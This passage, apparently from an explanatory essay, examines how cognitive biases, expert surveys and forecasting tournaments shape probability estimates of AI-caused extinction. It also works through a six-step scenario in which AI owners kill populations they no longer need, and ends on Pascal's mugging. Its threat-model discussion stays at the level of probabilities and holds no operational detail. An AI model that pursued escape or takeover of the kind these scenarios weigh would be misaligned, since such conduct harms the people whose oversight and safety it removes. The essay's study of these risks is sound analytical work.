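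Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland that year at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

The usual lesson is that added detail makes a story more convincing, although it can only make the story less probable. A story with a date, a company and a fleet of drones may seem more likely than the bare claim that AI will get out of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, draws this lesson in *Conjunction Fallacy* and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

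But nobody in these two experiments saw both versions, so the people who read the shorter one may have made the mistake. A student who reads only about a flood may not think of earthquakes and may guess too low. If so, the longer version reminded its readers of a cause the others had overlooked, and the 2.2% was the worse estimate. The experiments can't show which explanation is right. A detailed AI scenario could therefore make listeners overrate that story while correcting their underestimate of the overall danger.

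Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank by likelihood what a police investigation might find. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked that above his being a drug addict. When it said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though he could have killed for many other reasons. Motives had the same effect in similar problems when they were plausible but did not come to mind unprompted.

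The elimination scenario includes a motive of this kind, since it says the owners of AI might kill a population because they no longer needed its work. Few people would think of this motive unprompted, but once somebody suggests it, the killing is easier to believe. The premise about what owners want may therefore seem better supported than it is.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an effect in the opposite direction. People who judge by imagining scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. The failure of a careful plan is an outcome of the second kind, and so is the failure of a company's safeguards, since many different oversights could cause it. Someone who pictures ways the safeguards could fail, and finds each one far-fetched, may underestimate the overall chance of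 failure.

### Imagining the outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference in either experiment.

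Outcomes tend to seem more likely when they are easy to imagine. Decades of films have made killer robots easy to imagine, which should inflate belief in them. The same effect may make disaster seem less likely to someone who spends the working day imagining AI curing cancer. People may also underestimate the likelihood of routes to extinction that no one has yet described, because these are hard to picture.

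The headlines about catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made readers more concerned about it, but people can worry more about something without thinking it more likely.

### Fear and probability

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, examined how strong feelings affect the weight people give to probability. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) reports the median answers:

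| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much when the outcome was a shock.

Sunstein calls this probability neglect and distinguishes it from overestimating a probability. A frightened person may accept that the chance of harm is 1% and still act much as they would if it were 50%. The effect therefore increases people's demands on the government more than their estimates of the risk. For example, a voter may want a ban on superintelligence without ever having considered how likely superintelligence is to kill anyone.

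The evidence for this is weaker than the shock figures suggest. Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment by 173% when the description was plain and by 81% when it was gruesome, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks, and weighted the probabilities much as people do when the outcomes are money. Fear may therefore matter less when people make a real choice than when they answer a hypothetical question.

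Sunstein also describes a tendency to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". In insurance experiments, people pay almost nothing to cover a risk below a certain probability, but above it they pay much more than the expected loss. The same tendency can lead someone to underreact to a 0.5% risk from AI by treating it as zero, then overreact by panicking when the estimate rises to 2%.

### Growth that doubles

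People who underestimate how fast something grows will also underestimate the dangers that depend on its growth. In an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), participants saw a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and estimated its value five steps later. If the series continues exponentially, it reaches about 22,000 by then. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

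However, the participants had not learned what rule produced the numbers, so their answers weren't necessarily wrong. The psychologist Gregory Jones makes this objection in *Perception of inflation* (1984), but also describes a test by Gideon Keren that avoids the problem. Keren told participants that a price had risen to $3 at 70% inflation and asked what it would be after 13 more years at the same rate. The median guess was $20.70, while the correct answer is $2,971.

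More data does not seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), people made much smaller errors when they learned how long a quantity took to double than when they learned its percentage growth rate. METR uses doubling times, the less misleading form, to report growth in its AI time horizons.

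The bias can affect political opinions too. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In a second study, a reminder that cases were doubling every three days improved the guesses and increased support for social distancing. In a third, participants who forecast the next 15 days in three-day steps arrived at final numbers 173% higher than those who guessed the total at once, and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

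This effect makes the AI scenarios seem less likely, since both depend on machines becoming far more capable. But correcting for it can lead people to overestimate growth. The United States had about 200,000 known coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If they had kept doubling every three days, the whole population would have caught the virus by early May. The actual count at the start of May was about 1.1 million, partly because people had changed their behaviour.

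Harvey and Reimers found that, when forecasting, people flatten steep trends but steepen shallow ones, and concluded that people have adapted to the trends they usually see. Expecting a steep trend to flatten may therefore be a good habit that fails when the trend stays steep.

### Absurdity

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky offers a more general explanation for dismissal, arguing that people treat whatever is very unlike their experience as improbable. This saves time, since most bizarre claims are false and nobody can investigate them all. But it works badly for new technology. In 1900, most people would probably have laughed at the idea of a heart transplant, or of one bomb destroying a city.

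This argument rests on history rather than an experiment, and the examples are easy to select because we remember ridiculous-sounding predictions better when they came true. Still, it describes how people often talk about AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. He also said that they don't hold water, but that is a claim about the arguments themselves and would need reasons.

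### What people say about extinction

Most people don't seem to find human extinction absurd, since in surveys they don't put its probability close to zero. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports online surveys and experiments from 2022 to 2024. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, a difference that was not statistically significant. A survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk had found a median of 6%.

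These estimates may not be settled beliefs. In a later American sample, the median was 12%, but it was 5% among people who had just had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The researchers had hoped the training would make people give extinction a higher priority, but it lowered their estimates without changing their priorities.

People's stated priorities depend heavily on how the question is asked. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When a different American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind homelessness and law and order. American participants said extinction would need to be about 30% likely before it deserved to come first, while Chinese participants said 40%.

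An experiment with 1,000 Americans counts against the idea that people give human extinction a low priority because they think it is too unlikely. Half of them first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which lowered the median probability of extinction they required to make it a priority from 20% to 9.5%. But they gave extinction no more priority over health care, education and other issues than the other half did. People may decide on their priorities first and come up with a required probability when a researcher asks for one.

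Polls about AI usually measure worry. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. A person can be somewhat concerned about a 1% risk or a 50% risk, so the poll shows that many people take the possibility seriously but not how likely they think it is.

People may also differ over how bad extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In each of the groups below, 78% to 92% ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% dying, or from 80% dying to everyone dying. Those who chose the second step regard extinction as uniquely bad.

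| What participants considered | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The same losses among zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People unable to have children, with nobody killed | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

The figures include only participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless someone mentions it.

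That lowers concern about extinction but doesn't directly affect how likely people think it is. It also isn't clearly a bias. The first step kills about 6.4 billion people alive today and the second about 1.6 billion more, so someone who cares mainly about living people should find the first step worse. The last group was also told that survivors would be far happier than people are now, which is a good reason to answer differently. The unprompted view makes the elimination scenario more alarming, because if killing 80% of humanity is most of what is bad about killing everyone, it is little comfort that the killers would survive and rebuild.

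### Who is speaking

The same claim can seem more or less likely depending on who makes it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested this with welfare policy in *Party Over Policy* (2003). When students weren't told which party backed which programme, liberals preferred a generous one and conservatives a strict one. Once they learned which programme their own party supported, they tended to favour it, whether it was generous or strict. They also denied that the party had influenced them.

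Lammers and colleagues found in their coronavirus study that conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did. The researchers connect this difference with Donald Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but did not test what caused it.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, nearly equal shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Trump later called the fear of AI a hoax, and Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. If a wide gap between the parties opens after those speeches, party leaders are a more likely cause than anything Republicans or Democrats have separately learned about AI. The gap could mean that one party underestimates the danger, that the other overestimates it, or both.

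When sources disagree, people may also give more weight to the more frightening one. Sunstein describes an experiment by W. Kip Viscusi in which participants received conflicting information about a risk from the government and from industry. They treated the higher estimate as more informative, whichever source it came from. If the same is true of AI, a televised debate between a worried researcher and a calm one could leave viewers more worried, even if the calm researcher had the better arguments.

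### Too vague or too detailed

Jacob Coxon's critics complained that his warning lacked specifics. According to Gulf News, he wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

If a speaker says only that AI could kill everyone, listeners have nothing to picture and may conclude that the speaker has nothing in mind. A story with a laboratory, a virus and a date is easier to picture, but it is less probable than the general warning because every detail has to be true. It also gives critics more to attack. To show that a superintelligence could do terrible harm in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The paper clips make his point memorable, but they also give critics something to laugh at.

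A detail can also make a story less convincing if it clashes with the rest, unlike the earthquake in the flood experiment. Tversky and Kahneman found that students thought it less likely that a man was both bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than that either was true alone. Most people know that earthquakes can cause floods, but someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may find that a robot factory fits a story about AI about as poorly as jazz fits a man bored by music. The same details could therefore put off a sceptic and make a worried listener too confident.

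A speaker can partly avoid this by attaching the probability to the general claim and presenting the story as one example. If a particular story in which AI kills everyone has a 0.5% chance of coming true, the chance that AI kills everyone by some route is at least 0.5%. Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to show that an outcome is feasible or to set bounds on its probability. Refuting the story then removes only that 0.5%, unless the flaw is in a step that the other routes also need.

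The RAND report on extinction found one such step, which is that an AI would have to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. A speaker who explains how it could do so strengthens the case for many scenarios, whereas describing the drones strengthens the case for at most one. Listeners can estimate the chance of the general outcome before they hear the story, and then ask which facts in the story, if any, justify changing that estimate.

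### Biased people can be right

People who fear AI sometimes say that sceptics can't grasp exponential growth, and sceptics say that the fearful have watched too many films. Each side may be right about the other's bias, but a bias can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, a passenger who is afraid of flying because of a film may still be on a plane with a faulty engine.

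No one can add up the biases and correct for the total. The experiments measured percentages, rankings and dollars, mostly about other subjects, and none shows how far a person's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is from the truth. Knowing about a bias is a reason to give less weight to the mere fact that someone holds a belief, especially if they would probably have held it whatever the evidence.

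Tom might tell Ruth that she fears company robots because the idea is vivid, and Ruth might answer that Tom doesn't realize how quickly a fleet of ten could become a fleet of 10,000. To find out whether a company could use the fleet against a city, they would still have to ask who can give it orders and who could stop it.

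## How much weight can probability estimates of AI catastrophe bear?

Many AI experts will give their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios collected several of these estimates in September 2026. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99% and Elon Musk about 20%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

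A P(doom) is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Someone who says 10% thinks the disaster is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. We can check ordinary forecasts because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, since it can happen at most once and nobody would survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

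### One name for several questions

People often repeat a P(doom) without its time span, or with the wrong one. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted this correctly but then described it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) had "this decade" in its summary and "the next decade" in its text. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over four years it is about 2.6% a year.

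Some estimates have no time span. For example, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Over a long enough period, even a small yearly risk can add up to near-certainty.

The estimates also cover different disasters. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is for a catastrophic outcome, which needn't be extinction. MIT Sloan reports that in a study of AI experts, participants judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. The study's definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed while killing fewer than 2,000 people.

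Estimates also depend on assumptions about regulation. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Low estimates may assume the opposite. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% without regulation and 1% with it, and that regulation is 80% likely, their overall estimate is 2.8%. If a government then decided not to regulate because 2.8% seemed low, the risk by the same forecaster's reckoning would be 10%.

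### Surveys of researchers

The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts, which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked about half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording.

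AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. The median does not show how widely the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 survey invitations drew a response. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The other invited researchers may well hold similar views, but if worried people were more likely to respond, the survey overstates how worried the field is. It shows that hundreds of published researchers take the risk seriously, but is weaker evidence that half of all researchers do. People at the leading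 AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Wording also had a large effect on the same survey's forecasts of progress. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be 56 years later than the first. If wording can shift researchers' answers about their own subject by half a century, their answers about extinction may be just as unstable.

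Smaller surveys depend even more on who takes part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said too little was known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

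*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text that includes the published surveys, so their agreement with the surveyed researchers is probably not independent evidence.

### A forecasting tournament and its score

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a tournament that brought experts together with "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate at predicting events a few months or years ahead. The 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers rewarded participants on such questions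 for predicting each other's forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could win prizes for persuading others.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting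 Research Institute*.

This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, though perhaps not by much. Suppose they thought fast progress was 10% likely and would make extinction five times as probable as slow progress would. If they now thought fast progress was 50% likely, their estimate would rise from 0.38% to about 0.8%, still far below the experts' 3%. To raise it further, they would have to change their minds about what very capable AI would do, and no question about test scores could settle that.

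### What divides the worried from the sceptical

The institute then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. In a study published in 2024, it brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

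Answering one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Their estimates were much closer on a different question, about severe harm of many kinds from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. So part of the disagreement was about how soon a disaster would come and how complete it would be.

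*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a new version of the podcast study described earlier, found a similar pattern in public debate. Across thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of AI. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures step by step, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that one failure could leave no chance to recover. Neither a reliable safety record for today's models nor a serious but recoverable accident would show which of them is right.

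### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

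| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thinks the two futures equally likely should put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. The disaster in this question would kill more than 800 million people but needn't come near extinction, so the 10% is not comparable with the tournament's 3%. It also differs from the 10% from AI Impacts, which had no end date and included disempowerment.

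These questions are much better than a bare P(doom) because they state the number of deaths, the date and the assumed pace of progress. The answers are still hard to report correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report for the panel after readers noticed that it had presented panellists' guesses about one another's later answers as the probabilities of events. A discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

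Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. These figures suggest that the people with the best forecasting records are not generally relaxed about AI, and that their large gap with the experts in 2022 was about whether harm would grow into extinction.

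### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

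An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that such a count would probably give a very low probability, but for present technology rather than the systems people fear.

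Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, shows how much the choice of reference class matters. One of his comparisons is with the share of the world's resources that humans took over as a newly intelligent species. The result ranges from less than one in a billion to 50%, depending on whether one counts land, biomass or the decline of wildlife, and on how exceptional one considers humans to be. The weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, but the weighted geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence, is 0.0141%.

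A tested theory can take the place of past cases in estimating a probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists know how often small ones hit the Earth, can extrapolate to large ones, and can calculate how much dust an impact would throw up. No equivalent theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

The estimate then rests on the forecaster's judgement. A good record might be a reason to trust that judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence, and that scores hardly reveal whether someone overestimates the risk of rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%. The second forecaster can overestimate a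 one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

The general point is right, but that number assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question had a true probability below 1%. A simpler test also works. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, that forecaster was probably exaggerating, because with true risks of 1% there would be only about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no disasters. Enough forecasts can therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks, but they wouldn't show how well the forecaster understands AI.

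Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high P(doom) can be a sign of loyalty among those who work on AI safety. They leave aside reasons estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. But the burden of proof doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is, so a reader who wants to know the probability needs to consider both kinds of reasons. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is one reason their estimates may be too low.

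Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. If 15% can sound reassuring, people can't tell from the number how worried to be.

### A decision implies a number

One reply is that putting beliefs into numbers makes people accountable. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let us see who consistently predicts AI progress well. If a forecaster repeatedly gives 10% to things that happen, we can see that the forecasts are bad, which we couldn't do if the forecaster had said only "there is a serious risk." Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for forecasts of AI progress,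 and recommend forecasting economic effects and what AI can do. The dispute is about whether skill at those forecasts is any evidence of skill at estimating the risk of extinction.

Another reply, from a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that uncertainty also weakens their own position. The two say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is itself a judgement about how probable extinction is with and without restrictions, and it has no better reference class than anyone else's.

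A government also can't avoid the question by declining to state a probability, because its decision implies one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a disaster that kills 800 million people by a tenth, and the government values each life saved at $1 million. The precaution is then worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 8,000. A government that accepts those figures and still refuses the precaution is acting as if the probability were lower.

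The implied number isn't evidence about AI, and a refusal may have other reasons, such as doubt that the precaution would work. But the example shows why a very rough estimate can be useful. The government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%, since both are far above 1 in 8,000. If the precaution cost a thousand times as much, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the government would need a more precise estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible works well for cheap precautions but gives little guidance on expensive ones.

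### Six steps, two answers

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for the elimination scenario. Someone who wants one can split the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, did this for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, but stressed that some inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

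Suppose Tom and Ruth, the neighbours who argued about armed robots, try this with the six premises of the elimination argument. They want to estimate the chance that, before 2100, people who control AI deliberately kill at least 10 million people they no longer need. All their figures are invented.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace nearly all the labour the owners depend on | 50% | 90% |
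| A few people control the machines | 10% | 60% |
| Force no longer needs human soldiers | 30% | 80% |
| Everyone else loses their leverage | 20% | 70% |
| At least one person in control wants the killing | 0.1% | 10% |
| Nothing else stops it | 10% | 50% |
| **All six** | **0.00003%** | **1.5%** |

Both columns are defensible. Tom's first figure fits the researchers' forecast of 2098 for automating every occupation, while Ruth relies on their forecast of 2042 for automating every task. On the second premise, Tom agrees with LeCun that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, but Ruth thinks a company that automates its own research could get far ahead of the others. Tom expects armies to keep people in charge of weapons and voters to keep their power. Ruth expects competition between states to force armies to give up human control, and doubts that votes will matter much afterwards.

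For the fifth premise, Tom and Ruth both imagine ten owners. Tom gives each owner a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting a massacre, while Ruth gives each a 1 in 100 chance. Tom is also more confident that a rival power would step in.

Ruth's result is about 50,000 times Tom's, yet they differ by a factor of six or less on five of the six premises. Their disagreements about the first four premises multiply to a factor of about 100. The fifth premise, about the owners' motives, contributes another factor of 100, and the last a factor of 5. More research on automation would help with the first premise, where they are already closest, but not with the fifth, where they are furthest apart.

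If we think Tom and Ruth equally likely to be right, the chance of the killing is the ordinary average of their estimates, about 0.76%. Almost all of that comes from Ruth's estimate. If Tom made his a thousand times smaller, the average would hardly change. Anyone who wants to call the risk negligible therefore has to explain why Ruth's figures are very unlikely to be right, rather than only add detail to Tom's case.

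### Linked steps and missing routes

The multiplication is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People easily forget this and estimate each step's overall probability instead. Ruth might think that, overall, there is a 55% chance that a few people will control the machines, a 45% chance that force will stop needing soldiers and a 32% chance that everyone else will lose their leverage. If she multiplied these by her 90% for automation, she would get about 7% for the first four premises together, rather than the 30% in her table.

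The 7% is too low because the steps have common causes. AI that can do nearly all work can probably do most of a soldier's work too, and if a few people own that AI, everyone else is already losing power. Splitting a step into smaller ones makes the mistake worse. Five sub-steps at 80% each multiply to 33%, even if the first would make the other four almost certain.

Linked steps can also make an estimate too high. For example, fear of the public is a motive for killing people only while the public still has some leverage. If Ruth assumes the public is helpless when she estimates her fourth figure but still dangerous when she estimates her fifth, she has combined two futures that can't both happen.

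Another error, besides multiplying linked steps as if they were separate, is to forget that a disaster can happen in more than one way. The table covers only one route. A government funded by oil might not need a particular minority's labour, and might kill its members with ordinary soldiers, using AI to find them. That route requires neither full automation nor robot armies. If Tom gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000, his total rises from about 1 in 3 million to just over 1 in 1,000. If Ruth adds the same amount, her total rises from 1.5% to 1.6%, and the gap between their estimates shrinks from a factor of 50,000 to about 16.

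Tom would need to avoid counting the same future under two routes. But a tiny probability calculated by multiplying many steps is unreliable, because one overlooked route or one mistake in the reasoning can easily be more probable than the whole chain. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes a similar point that for low-probability disasters, the chance that the assessment is wrong often matters more than the assessment itself. Tom's estimate of 1 in 3 million depends on a six-step argument, so he should consider how often he has been wrong about such arguments before he shares it.

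## How improbable must a catastrophe be to be ignored?

Tom put the chance that the owners of AI will kill at least 10 million people they no longer need at about 1 in 3 million. Ten million deaths at those odds come to about three expected deaths, so anyone who goes by expected value can't treat the risk as zero, though most people would. A government that values each life at $1 million should be willing to spend about $3 million to remove it. On Ruth's estimate of 1.5%, the expected loss is about 150,000 deaths, and removing the risk is worth $150 billion.

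If a catastrophe is judged by its probability multiplied by the possible loss, no probability above zero is too small to count. A smaller probability justifies less spending, and eventually a negligible amount. That seems reasonable while the possible loss has a limit. But if someone can assume as large a loss as they like, they can justify spending any amount on even the tiniest probability.

### Pascal's mugging

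Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get the money. The arrows in this enormous number stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes.

The listener is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But under the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its description is, however large the things it describes. Adding one more arrow to the number in the threat lengthens the description by a single symbol, so the threat becomes only slightly less probable, while the number of victims grows beyond anything a person can picture. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of deaths will hand over the five dollars, and will keep paying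 as long as the stranger can think of larger numbers.

Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), turned the story into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if Pascal hands him his wallet. Pascal thinks there is 1 chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. At those odds, the expected gain is 100 days, and Pascal values the wallet at one day, so he hands it over. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the puzzle differs from Pascal's wager about God, where the reward is infinite.

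Baumann (2009) answered in *Counting on numbers* that the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal should trust him. Pascal himself reasons this way early in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of bringing back 100 livres but a much smaller chance of bringing back 20,000. If a reward ten times as large is always at least ten times less credible, a larger promise never improves the deal.

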